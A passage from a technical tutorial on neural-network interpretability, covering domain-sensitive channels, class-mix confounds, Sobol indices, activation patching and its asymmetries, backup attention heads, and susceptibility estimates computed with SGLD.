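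Guo and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, for each of the four possible choices. Average accuracy rose from 81.00% to 86.66%. On DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles and 345 categories, a ResNet-50 improved from 40.50% to 44.37%. On PACS, the largest difference in channel means between training styles fell by 45%, and the average difference between the training styles and the unseen one fell by 44%. (These are differences in raw activations, so a network with smaller activations would also show a fall.)

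The improvement doesn't show that the scores found the right channels, because switching off random channels also helps. In the paper's comparison, PLACE, an earlier method that drops random channels, reached 84.51% on PACS. DomainDrop reached 85.06% without its two refinements (dropping channels in one layer at a time, and training the network to give consistent answers when different channels are off). The two methods differ in other ways, but targeting domain-sensitive channels may account for only a small part of the gain.

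### When a change in the class mix looks like sensitivity

Guo and colleagues averaged over all the images in each style without matching the classes. If one style has more dogs than another, a channel that detects dogs will have different means in the two styles, even if style has no effect on it.

Suppose a unit's mean activation is 5 on dogs and 1 on everything else. If dogs appear in 10% of the images in A and 50% of those in B, the unit's mean is 1.4 over A and 3 over B. The unit seems to have shifted by 1.6, although its mean activation on each kind of image has not changed.

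If the labels are known, we can separate the two causes. Let p(c) be the proportion of class c in a collection and m(c) the unit's mean activation on that class. Then

μ_B − μ_A = Σ p_A(c) (m_B(c) − m_A(c)) + Σ (p_B(c) − p_A(c)) m_B(c).

The first sum is the change within classes, and the second is the change due to the mix. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.4 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Ranking units by the first sum removes the problem, as long as both collections contain every class.

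Research on batch normalisation shows how much the mix of classes in the data can shift units. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. People often adapt a network to new data by recomputing these two numbers on the new inputs, which assumes that any shift in them is unwanted. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) tested this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with fewer classes than in training. With only one class, accuracy fell below 50%. It stayed high when the last 16 of the network's 37 batch normalisation layers kept their old values, but keeping the old values in the first layers instead didn't help. Class mix therefore seems to affect deep layers most, and those are also the layers where people are most tempted to interpret a list of shifted units.

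Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, ran the network on training images of one class at a time and computed how far each channel's mean and standard deviation moved from their usual values. Adding up the distances over the classes gives a score for how strongly a channel depends on class.

The calculation uses only training data, so we can do it before any new data arrives. If the units that shift most also have high class scores, the first thing to check is whether the class mix has changed. The mix often changes in practice. Vianna and colleagues used two sets of ultrasound images from two hospitals. Fatty livers appeared in 84% of the images in one set and 69% in the other, and the machines and patients also differed.

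### Separating the causes by design

If we alter the images ourselves, we can vary the class and the type of alteration independently and calculate how much of a unit's variation each one explains. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) does this for AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 with twelve alterations, including blurring, rotation, greyscale conversion and erasing a rectangle. The other variables were the class, the order of the alterations, and whether an image came from the training set.

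Their main measure is the Sobol index. For a variable v and a unit's activation h,

S(v) = Var(E[h | v]) / Var(h).

To compute the first-order Sobol index of v, we average h for each value of v, take the variance of those averages, and divide by the total variance of h. The total Sobol index also includes every interaction between v and other variables. It equals 1 − Var(E[h | all variables except v]) / Var(h).

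For example, a unit's activation might be 0 on all pictures of cats, 2 on dark pictures of dogs and 6 on bright pictures of dogs. If the four combinations of class and brightness are equally common, its mean is 2 and its variance is 6. The class averages are 0 and 4, with a variance of 4, so the index for class is 0.67. The averages for dark and bright pictures are 1 and 3, with a variance of 1, so the index for brightness is 0.17. The remaining 0.17 is an interaction, because brightness matters only for dogs. The total index for brightness includes this interaction and is therefore 0.33. Shapley values divide the interaction equally, giving 0.75 to class and 0.25 to brightness, and always add up to the whole variance. They also remain valid when the variables depend on each other, whereas the Sobol decomposition assumes independence.

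In all three networks, the share explained by class rose with depth, and the share explained by the alterations generally fell. But some deep units remained sensitive to simple alterations. For example, a channel in the third of ResNet18's four stages responded to sideways pixel shifts and local blurring. The units most sensitive to one alteration weren't generally those with the highest variance, so a list of the most variable units would have missed them.

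A unit can have a high share and still move little, because one alteration can account for most of the variance in a unit that hardly varies. A high share also doesn't imply a large effect on the output. Flipping images horizontally produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks but lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3% to 56.2%, while converting images to greyscale lowered it to 34.0%.

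Kharyuk and colleagues checked their scores by using each map of sensitive positions to rescale activations in various ways, then comparing the resulting accuracies on original and altered images. If a map reflected real sensitivity to blurring, for example, the rescaling should have affected accuracy differently on blurred and original images. This difference was clearest for blurring, greyscale, erasing and changes of hue. It did not appear for flips, and the total Sobol indices mostly failed the test. The scores for different colour changes were also hard to tell apart, so a unit that seems sensitive to saturation may be sensitive to colour in general.

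### The same channels under shifts and learned attacks

Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, examined whether shifted data and attacks move the same units in SAM2, a model that outlines whichever object a user clicks on. They fine-tuned its mask decoder, the part that draws the outline, on frames from one video dataset, then ran it on 23 other datasets, including street scenes, microscope images and X-rays of luggage. For each of 32 channels in the decoder, they averaged the activations over the pixels of the labelled objects and subtracted the average for the original dataset.

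Channel 27 was among the three most shifted channels in 18 of the 23 datasets, channel 29 in 12, and channel 17 in 9. If the top three were random, each channel would appear about twice. But the 23 results aren't independent, because Zhou and colleagues compared every dataset with the same original dataset. They also used raw differences in means, so a channel with a large scale would often be in the top three. The datasets also contain different kinds of objects, and their classes could hardly have been matched.

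Their attack was a small network trained to make the model fail by changing the colours of objects and bending their outlines. Across the 32 channels, the shifts it caused correlated at 0.81 with the average shift over the 23 datasets, compared with −0.005 for random noise. Differences in scale between channels are unlikely to explain this alone, because the noise passed through the same channels.

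However, two methods that involve no adversary, and instead randomly vary or mix the statistics of image features, also showed this agreement. Their correlations were 0.815 and 0.824, although their shifts were about a tenth as large. The common factor is probably a change of visual style, which the new datasets and all three methods involve. Zhou and colleagues left PGD and patch attacks out of the comparison, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pixel attacks move the same channels as shifted data.

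It is also unclear how much these channels matter. Training with the learned attack raised the average segmentation score from 79.87 to 81.62, but training with random noise, which didn't target these channels, raised it to 80.81. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether restoring or altering channel 27 changed the outlines.

Fine-tuning changed the ranking. The fine-tuned SAM2 had larger shifts than the original, and different channels were among the top three for individual datasets. A list of sensitive units therefore applies only to the weights it was measured on, and even a short round of fine-tuning is a reason to measure again.

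### A checklist

- Use enough inputs. With 100 inputs in each of two unpaired collections, chance alone moves a typical unit's mean by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the largest chance shift among 512 units is about 0.45. With 1,000 inputs each, these figures fall to about 0.045 and 0.14. Pairs usually need fewer inputs, because subtracting the original removes the variation between images. Zhang and colleagues used 200 random images when they updated their list of sensitive units during training. A good test is to rank the units on two random halves of the data and see how many appear in the top 10% both times.
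- Include a random-noise control of the same size as the attack. For an ℓ∞ attack, add or subtract the full budget at random for each input number. Units that rank equally high under this noise are easy to move in general, and the attack has not singled them out. Zhang and colleagues took their noise from a standard set of corrupted images, so its size did not match that of their attacks. For unpaired data, also compare two random halves of A to see how large the scores are when nothing has changed.
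- Match the classes. Draw the same number of inputs per class from both collections, or rank by the change within classes. If the new data has no labels, the network's own predictions can stand in for them, but they are least reliable where the shift is largest. A unit that ranks high only with predicted labels needs checking on a small hand-labelled sample.
- Hold out some attacks. Rank the units with one attack, then measure their displacement under another that works differently, such as a patch attack after PGD, and under target classes that played no part in the ranking. For shifted data, rank on some datasets and test on the rest. If the overlap between the two lists is much lower than the overlap between two halves of the same data, the ranking describes one attack or dataset and not a general weakness of the network.

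## Tracing the effect of a moved unit to the output

A unit near the top of a displacement ranking may have little to do with the network's error. Later layers may give it small weights, or weights that favour the correct class and its rival equally. It may feed only ReLU units that stay off regardless of its value. Other units may cancel its movement, or a redundant unit may take over its function. To find out whether a unit causes the error, we have to change it directly and measure how the output changes.

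### How far a unit must move to flip the class

Suri and Evans score a unit by Δ, the smallest change to its activation that flips the predicted class. In most layers, finding Δ means trying many values. In the last hidden layer, the change at which a rival r catches up with the correct class y is

δ = (l_y − l_r) / (w_r − w_y),

where l is a class's score and w is the unit's weight towards that class. With several rivals, Δ is the smallest of these values, ignoring their signs.

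In the earlier example, with a lead of 2 and a weight difference of 0.5, the unit has to rise by 4 to close the lead. If its activation ranges from 0 to 3, even the largest possible rise would leave the correct class ahead by 0.5. If the weight difference is −0.5, the unit has to fall by 4, which is impossible for a ReLU unit whose activation is below 4.

A unit that cannot flip the class alone can still contribute to the flip. If four units would each need to rise by 4 to flip the class alone, they can together erase the lead of 2 by rising by 1 each. The share of the lead that a unit removes is its displacement divided by its required change δ, so one of these units removes 35% of the lead if it rises by 1.4. In the last hidden layer, these shares add up, and the rival overtakes the correct class when the total exceeds 1. Each share is the unit's mediated effect as a fraction of the lead,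 so it is more useful for explaining an error than displacement or Δ alone.

### Attacks aimed at a single unit

Suri and Evans also used their measure to design an attack. For each image, they took the unit with the smallest Δ and computed the output that the network would give if only that unit moved, by just enough to flip the class. They then searched within the perturbation budget for an input that produced nearly the same output. In the 16-unit version, they ran a separate attack for each of the 16 most sensitive units and counted a success if any of them worked. These are the success rates from 2020, in per cent, for ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

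| Network | 1 unit | 16 units | Full PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 34.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 15.7 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 98.1 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 31.9 | 48.6 | 62.3 |

It is tempting to conclude that a handful of units cause most adversarial errors, but the attack doesn't hold the other units still. It aims for a certain output, and any combination of movements that produces this output will do. In fact, attacks aimed at units that hardly vary over the dataset also found adversarial examples, although Suri and Evans thought it unlikely that any input could move those units far enough. The results show that a sensitive unit provides a good target for an attack, but they don't show that the attack works through that unit. (Removing the most sensitive units did not make the networks more robust either.)

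Suri and Evans trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on sensitive units. Full PGD fooled the network on 49.5% of images, but the 16-unit attack fooled it on 66.9%, so testing with PGD alone overstated the network's robustness.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching shows whether an error passes through a unit. Its two directions, insertion and restoration, provide different evidence. If inserting the unit's changed value into the original run makes the output worse, the original value was necessary for the correct output. If restoring the original value in the changed run repairs the output, that one change was sufficient to repair it.

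In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call insertion "noising" and restoration "denoising", and warn that the two are not symmetric.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) tested a vision transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one feed-forward layer with that layer's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in the first block raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. The prediction also changed when they did this in the second or third block instead.

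Setting a late unit back to its original value can restore the output even if the damage began much earlier, because that value was computed from all the earlier layers before they were disturbed. A restored output therefore shows that the damage passes through the unit, but not where it started.

Patching requires pairs of inputs, but a scan from a new machine has no matching scan from the old one. The better solution is usually to create pairs by imitating the shift, for example by giving old scans the new machine's colours and contrast. We could instead replace the unit's activation with its average over ordinary scans, but this also erases what the unit detected in this particular scan.

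### Cost and the gradient shortcut

Exact patching requires a separate run for every unit, pair and direction, while attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient by the displacement. The gradient at x is used to estimate the effect of insertion. Estimating the effect of restoration requires one more backward pass to compute the gradient at x′, and the sign of the product is reversed.

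| Method | Passes per pair for n units | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one direction | n + 2 forward | 10,002 |
| Exact patching, both directions | 2n + 2 forward | 20,002 |
| Attribution patching, one direction | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Attribution patching, both directions | 2 forward, 2 backward | 4 |

The estimate is exact in the last hidden layer if f is a difference between two class scores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the estimate can be far off in earlier layers, mainly because the layers after the unit are nonlinear.

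### Why the two directions disagree

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the results of insertion and restoration differ by an interaction term. Let f(x; hᵢ = v) again be the output on input x with unit i set to v, and define

lossᵢ = f(x) − f(x; hᵢ = hᵢ(x′)),

gainᵢ = f(x′; hᵢ = hᵢ(x)) − f(x′),

interactionᵢ = f(x) − f(x; hᵢ = hᵢ(x′)) − f(x′; hᵢ = hᵢ(x)) + f(x′).

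The loss is how much the output falls under insertion, and the gain is how much it recovers under restoration. Substituting the definitions gives

lossᵢ = gainᵢ + interactionᵢ.

The interaction measures how much the unit's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

For example, suppose the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which acts as an AND gate because it is 1 only when both units are 1. An attack lowers both units from 1 to 0. Setting h₁ = 0 in the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the loss is 1. Restoring h₁ = 1 in the attacked run leaves the output at 0 because h₂ is still 0, so the gain is 0. If the output is instead min(h₁ + h₂, 1), an OR gate, either unit alone can make it 1, so the loss is 0 and the gain is 1.

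| Gate | f(x) | h₁ inserted | h₁ restored | f(x′) | Loss | Gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When an attack switches units off, insertion misses both units of the OR gate, and restoration misses both units of the AND gate. This reverses when an attack switches units on, as in the earlier example with ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where restoration finds the units of the AND gate. Using only one of the two methods can therefore miss units that the attack depends on.

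For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the interaction:

interactionᵢ = aᵀHb,

where a is the change in the unit's contribution to the next layers, b is the change in everything that bypasses the unit, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output between the runs. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over that range, and it is usually small if the two inputs produce similar activations.

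They tested this by patching every attention head in several language models and comparing the heads' ranking by loss with their ranking by gain. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. On a task where the model must name the person who receives something, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts swapped two names, but 0.509 when the altered prompt used three unrelated names. It was lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the naming task and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years.

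In GPT-2 small, even the most important heads ranked differently by gain and by loss, so the low correlations don't just reflect random order among heads that hardly matter. On the naming task with unrelated names, the head with the largest gain (2.575) had a loss of only 0.294 and ranked twelfth by loss. Another head had a gain of only 0.020 but a loss of 1.082, the second largest of all 144 heads. This head helps to detect repeated names, which is useful only when other heads are also working normally.

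The two directions may disagree even when an attacked image looks almost identical to the original, because the interaction depends on how far the activations move, and attacks can move late activations a long way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested only language models, so for image attacks it is best to measure the interaction on the images themselves.

### How backup units hide each other

The naming task in GPT-2 small also shows how redundancy can distort a ranking. Three heads do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting all three to zero lowers the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Both groups seem unimportant when removed separately,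 because the backups replace the main heads and normally do little themselves.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite an earlier study in which it made up for about 70% of the loss, so a main unit often still has a visible effect. Idle backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as an irrelevant unit, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart.

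One method measures each candidate backup head's effect twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by the increase. This takes two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads instead did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40%, so the method needs the right main group.

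The list of eight documented backup heads is a rough standard, because the researchers who compiled it used a threshold they called arbitrary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the test by patching the main heads with values from an altered prompt. The effects of three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads then changed by less than 0.02, while another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also disputes part of the backup explanation, reporting that the opposition between these heads is already present in the undisturbed model. Which units count as backups therefore depends partly on how we disable the main ones. In a study of attacks, it makes sense to use values from the attacked run.

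Groups of units can do more or less damage than their separate scores suggest. For two units A and B,

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B) + cross-interaction.

On a year-comparison task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of two neighbouring feed-forward layers with averages. Replacing one lowered the score by 0.374 and replacing the other by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. On the naming task, by contrast, patching the 26 heads known to be involved lowered the score by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong name once the 26 are patched.

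Joint tests can also separate explanations that single-unit tests cannot. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared rival hypotheses about how components interact. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between the hypotheses' predictions was more than ten times as large for joint interventions as for single ones.

### Activations that the network never produces

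A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and the network might never produce that combination by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two units whose activations always lie within a circle of radius r. One input puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the centre. Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value is normal by itself. The paper also reports that three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, produce activations in practice that differ from the network's natural ones.

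Some departures are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B makes a small network classify it as A. But this output comes only from a unit that is inactive on every natural input from either class. The patch therefore produces the expected answer without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

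They propose reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones, repeating the patch in different contexts, projecting patched activations towards the natural range, and checking for ReLU units that only the patch switches on. For methods that learn which directions to patch, they suggest an extra training loss that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same meaning. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this loss reduced the departures without lowering the method's accuracy. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departures are smaller.

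A later test supports this warning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which patches worked through those pathways. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying these patches. Limiting the later neurons to their natural ranges and checking whether the decision stayed the same worked better, but this was unreliable when the pathway used unusual combinations of individually normal values.

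In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons outside their natural ranges. This suggests that such dependence is uncommon in ordinary patching, although the check could miss unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, but that method deliberately searched for directions the model does not normally use.

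Attacks need a different standard, because the attacked activations may already be far from normal. It is better to check whether the patched run does something that neither the original nor the attacked run does. A simple way is to list the later units that are active only in the patched run. If the output depends on those units, the patch is not good evidence about the attack.

### A recommended order

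The best first step is to screen every unit with attribution patching, using the gradients at both the original and the changed inputs. We can average the absolute estimates over many input pairs and keep the units that rank high in either direction. This finds both units in each of the gate examples above, since the gradient is zero at one input but not at the other.

The length of the shortlist depends on its purpose. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that 256 exact measurements per layer were enough to find nearly all of the ten largest effects among the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Reducing the average relative error over all neurons to 1% required checking the 32 largest estimates on a grammar task, the 2,416 largest on the naming task and the 5,664 largest on a factual task.

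The next step is to patch each shortlisted unit in both directions. With 10,000 units and 200 pairs, screening takes 800 passes and patching the top 200 units exactly takes about 80,000, compared with 4 million for every unit. If a unit has a high loss and a high gain, it can cause much of the error alone, and restoring it repairs much of the error. If only the loss is high, the unit can cause the error, but restoring it is not enough because other units have moved too. If only the gain is high, the error depends on this unit and on others.

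Finally, we should patch groups of different sizes, such as the top 10 and the top 100, and compare them with random groups of the same size from the same layers. To find backup units, we can insert the attacked values of the top group and screen the remaining units again. This second screening can use gradients, since a gradient-based version of Gong and colleagues' method did almost as well as the exact one (93.8% against 94.1%). If the top group carries the attack, inserting its attacked values should reproduce most of the error and restoring its original values should remove most of it, including on pairs we did not use to choose the group.

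## Measuring how components respond to a change in the training data

Susceptibility estimates how strongly each part of a network would respond if the training data changed slightly. Such a change would also change the weights that fit the data, whereas the earlier measures keep the weights fixed and change the network's input.

Suppose a language model was trained on ordinary web text, and its users begin to send it source code. Displacement shows which units behave unusually when the model reads code. It doesn't show which parts of the model would change if its developers added 1% more code to the training data, because the weights stay fixed during the measurement. The parts that would change may have little overlap with the units that behave unusually.

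*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibility as a way to study language models. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak external field. For language models, the change in the data takes the place of the field.

### Definition

Training produces a single set of weights, w\*, but many other settings fit the data almost as well. The definition covers all of them by giving each setting a probability, called the posterior:

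p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) π(w).

L(w) is the average loss over the data distribution q, n is the number of training examples, β is the inverse temperature, and π(w) is the prior, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The larger nβ is, the more the posterior concentrates on weights with a low loss.

Now replace a small proportion h of the data with data from another distribution q′, such as source code:

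q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

In this section, h is the proportion of new data in the mixture, not an activation. If L′ is the average loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L.

An observable φ(w) is any number that depends on the weights. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for its average over the posterior for the mixture. Its susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the new data come in, divided by nβ:

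χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0.

To study one component, such as an attention head, split the weights into the component's own weights v and all the others, u. The component-restricted loss keeps the others at their trained values u\*:

φ_C = L(u\*, v) − L(w\*).

The quantity measured for each component is the rise in the loss when only that component's weights change. Its average over the posterior is larger when the data constrain more of those weights. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the component's complexity as the data shift.

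### Why the response is a covariance

It seems that measuring χ should require training on the new mixture, but it doesn't. Written out in full, the average is

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw / ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw.

To differentiate it at h = 0, apply the quotient rule. The numerator contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩, where both averages use the posterior for the original data. Adding them and dividing by nβ gives

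χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The response to new data can be calculated from random variation in the weights under the old data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why intuitively. Adding a little new data multiplies the probability of each weight setting by e^(−nβhΔL). This makes settings that do better than average on the new data more probable, and those that do worse less probable. The average of φ changes only if φ tends to differ between the two groups.

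### An example with one weight

For a model with a single weight w, a flat prior, and the loss L = w²/2, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(nβ). If the loss on the new data is L′ = (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1, then ΔL = L′ − L = ½ − w.

For the observable w, the covariance formula gives χ = −Cov(w, ½ − w) = Var(w) = 1/(nβ). We can check this directly. The loss on the mixture is (w − h)²/2 plus a constant, so the posterior mean is h. Its derivative with respect to h is 1, and dividing by nβ gives 1/(nβ) again.

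The susceptibility of the observable w²/2 is zero because its covariance with w is zero by symmetry. The average of w²/2 still changes with h, since it equals 1/(2nβ) + h²/2, but the second term has zero slope at h = 0, so a first-order measure doesn't detect the change. If nβ is 100 and a fifth of the data is new, the average rises from 0.005 to 0.025.

This matters because w²/2 is the component-restricted loss of this small model, the same kind of observable that Baker and colleagues use. If the new loss is a(w − 1)²/2, which is a times as steeply curved as the old one, the susceptibility of w²/2 becomes (1 − a)/(2(nβ)²). This depends on the difference in curvature but does not reflect the new data's pull on the weight towards 1. In a real network the loss is not exactly quadratic, so the pull can also have some effect. Even so, a susceptibility near zero is weak evidence that a component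 would stay the same.

### Estimating it

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network, so the estimator explores only the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

1. Replace the prior with a penalty on distance from w\*. The local posterior is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where L_n is the loss on a sample of data and γ is the strength of localisation.
2. Draw weight settings from it using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step replaces w by w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε ξ, where ε is the step size, the gradient comes from a small random batch, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. For a component, only its own weights move.
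3. At each draw, record the rise in the ordinary loss, and the loss on the new data minus the ordinary loss.
4. Calculate the covariance of these two lists and reverse its sign.
5. Run several independent chains and average the results, since successive draws in one chain resemble each other.

Baker and colleagues used four chains of 200 draws, with γ = 300, nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001.

The new data can be a single token y in a context x. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss, which gives a per-token susceptibility. Averaging these over a dataset gives the dataset's susceptibility, so one set of draws can score any number of tokens and datasets. Baker and colleagues checked this by comparing the averages with susceptibilities estimated directly from mixtures containing 10% new data. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.8, where the theory predicts 10.

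The sign of the susceptibility suggests whether a head helps or hinders a prediction. Suppose three draws of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and change the relative loss on one token by −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The covariance is 0.0067, so the susceptibility is −0.0067. Changes that damage the head's contribution also damage this prediction, so the head probably helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive score suggests that the head works against the prediction, which they call "suppression". They interpret the signs only after subtracting each head's average score over all tokens.

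The scores of many tokens form a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head. Principal component analysis can find patterns that several heads share. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the heads' scores that varies most across tokens, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Scores for different datasets aren't directly comparable, because a dataset that differs more from the training data will usually produce larger responses. Ranking heads within one dataset is safer. The weight rescaling that makes raw gains arbitrary can also change susceptibilities, because the penalty in step 1 treats every weight alike.

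### Results from a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. It had been trained on the Pile, a large collection of text that includes web pages, code, patents and legal opinions. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each kind of text and analysed the two layers separately.

The first principal component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads. Its scores were high for the ends of words, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and low for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret the component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

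The way they calculate the scores may contribute to this uniformity. Their estimator takes the average ⟨φΔL⟩ from draws that move one head, but takes ⟨ΔL⟩ from draws that move every weight in the model. The result is a covariance plus an extra term, which depends on how much more a token's loss rises when the whole model is disturbed. If that rise is large, the extra term is nearly the same for every head apart from a scale factor, which standardising the columns removes. This would produce a uniform first component whatever the heads do. It would also give high scores to tokens that the model predicts confidently, such as the ends of words, because their loss has the most room to rise. However, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its ordinary loss, which is evidence against this explanation.

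The second component separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model, although it explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". Earlier work had traced it to three heads in the first layer and two in the second. All five had positive weights in the second component, and the other eleven heads had negative weights. A random division of a layer's eight heads into two groups would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching the known division, and the component's division matched in both layers. The same separation appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts.

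The third component was less clear. It gave positive weights to five heads, three of which earlier experiments had linked to matching brackets.

These results show that the method can recover a known circuit, which is easier than finding an unknown one. In a larger model, nobody would know in advance to examine the component that explains 0.39% of the variance.

The per-token scores can also explain why a head responds to a particular shift. One first-layer head had an unusually negative susceptibility to code from GitHub. Most of its negative score came from the space token, which is common in code. Its average score on spaces was −1.89, compared with −1.49 for a neighbouring head, and this difference accounted for about a third of the gap between the two heads' negative totals. Scores also depended on context. In scientific papers, one head had positive scores for "to" as an ordinary word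 and negative scores for "to" inside a LaTeX command.

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibility with the effect of removing a head, for two heads on two datasets, and found almost no correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibility adds new information. It also means that a high susceptibility doesn't imply a large effect on the output. Finding out whether a component causes an error on unfamiliar inputs still requires patching it.

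The method is expensive mainly because each component needs its own set of draws. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to measure all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B, a public language model, or about $13 per head. At the same rate, 10,000 neurons would cost about $130,000, so for now the method suits heads and whole layers better than neurons.

### Larger models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to study inputs rather than components. It calculated the susceptibilities of every attention head in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters of tokens that produced similar responses. Some clusters separated different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for emphasis. Others grouped different tokens with the same function, such as single-letter variables after a multiplication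 sign.

About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had learned from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling becomes harder as the number of weights grows, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which makes the clusters less distinct.

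Such clusters describe a shift in the data in more detail than a phrase like "more code" does. For example, they could show that most of a head's response comes from closing tags in web pages.

### Testing the predictions by retraining

A susceptibility is a prediction about what training would do, so the best test is to change the data and train again. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with the 3-million-parameter model. They reversed the calculation. If the response matrix χ turns a change in the data dh into a change in the observables dμ, then its pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired response:

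dh = χ⁺ dμ.

To target the induction circuit, researchers changed the weight of each training token according to its score on the second principal component. The circuit formed earlier when the tokens associated with induction had more weight, and later or not at all when they had less.

This result is the best evidence that susceptibilities of components predict something about training. The theory didn't guarantee it, because the theory concerns a posterior, while ordinary training follows gradients to a single solution. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis. The experiment tests only the direction of the response for one circuit, so it doesn't show whether the scores rank individual heads correctly.

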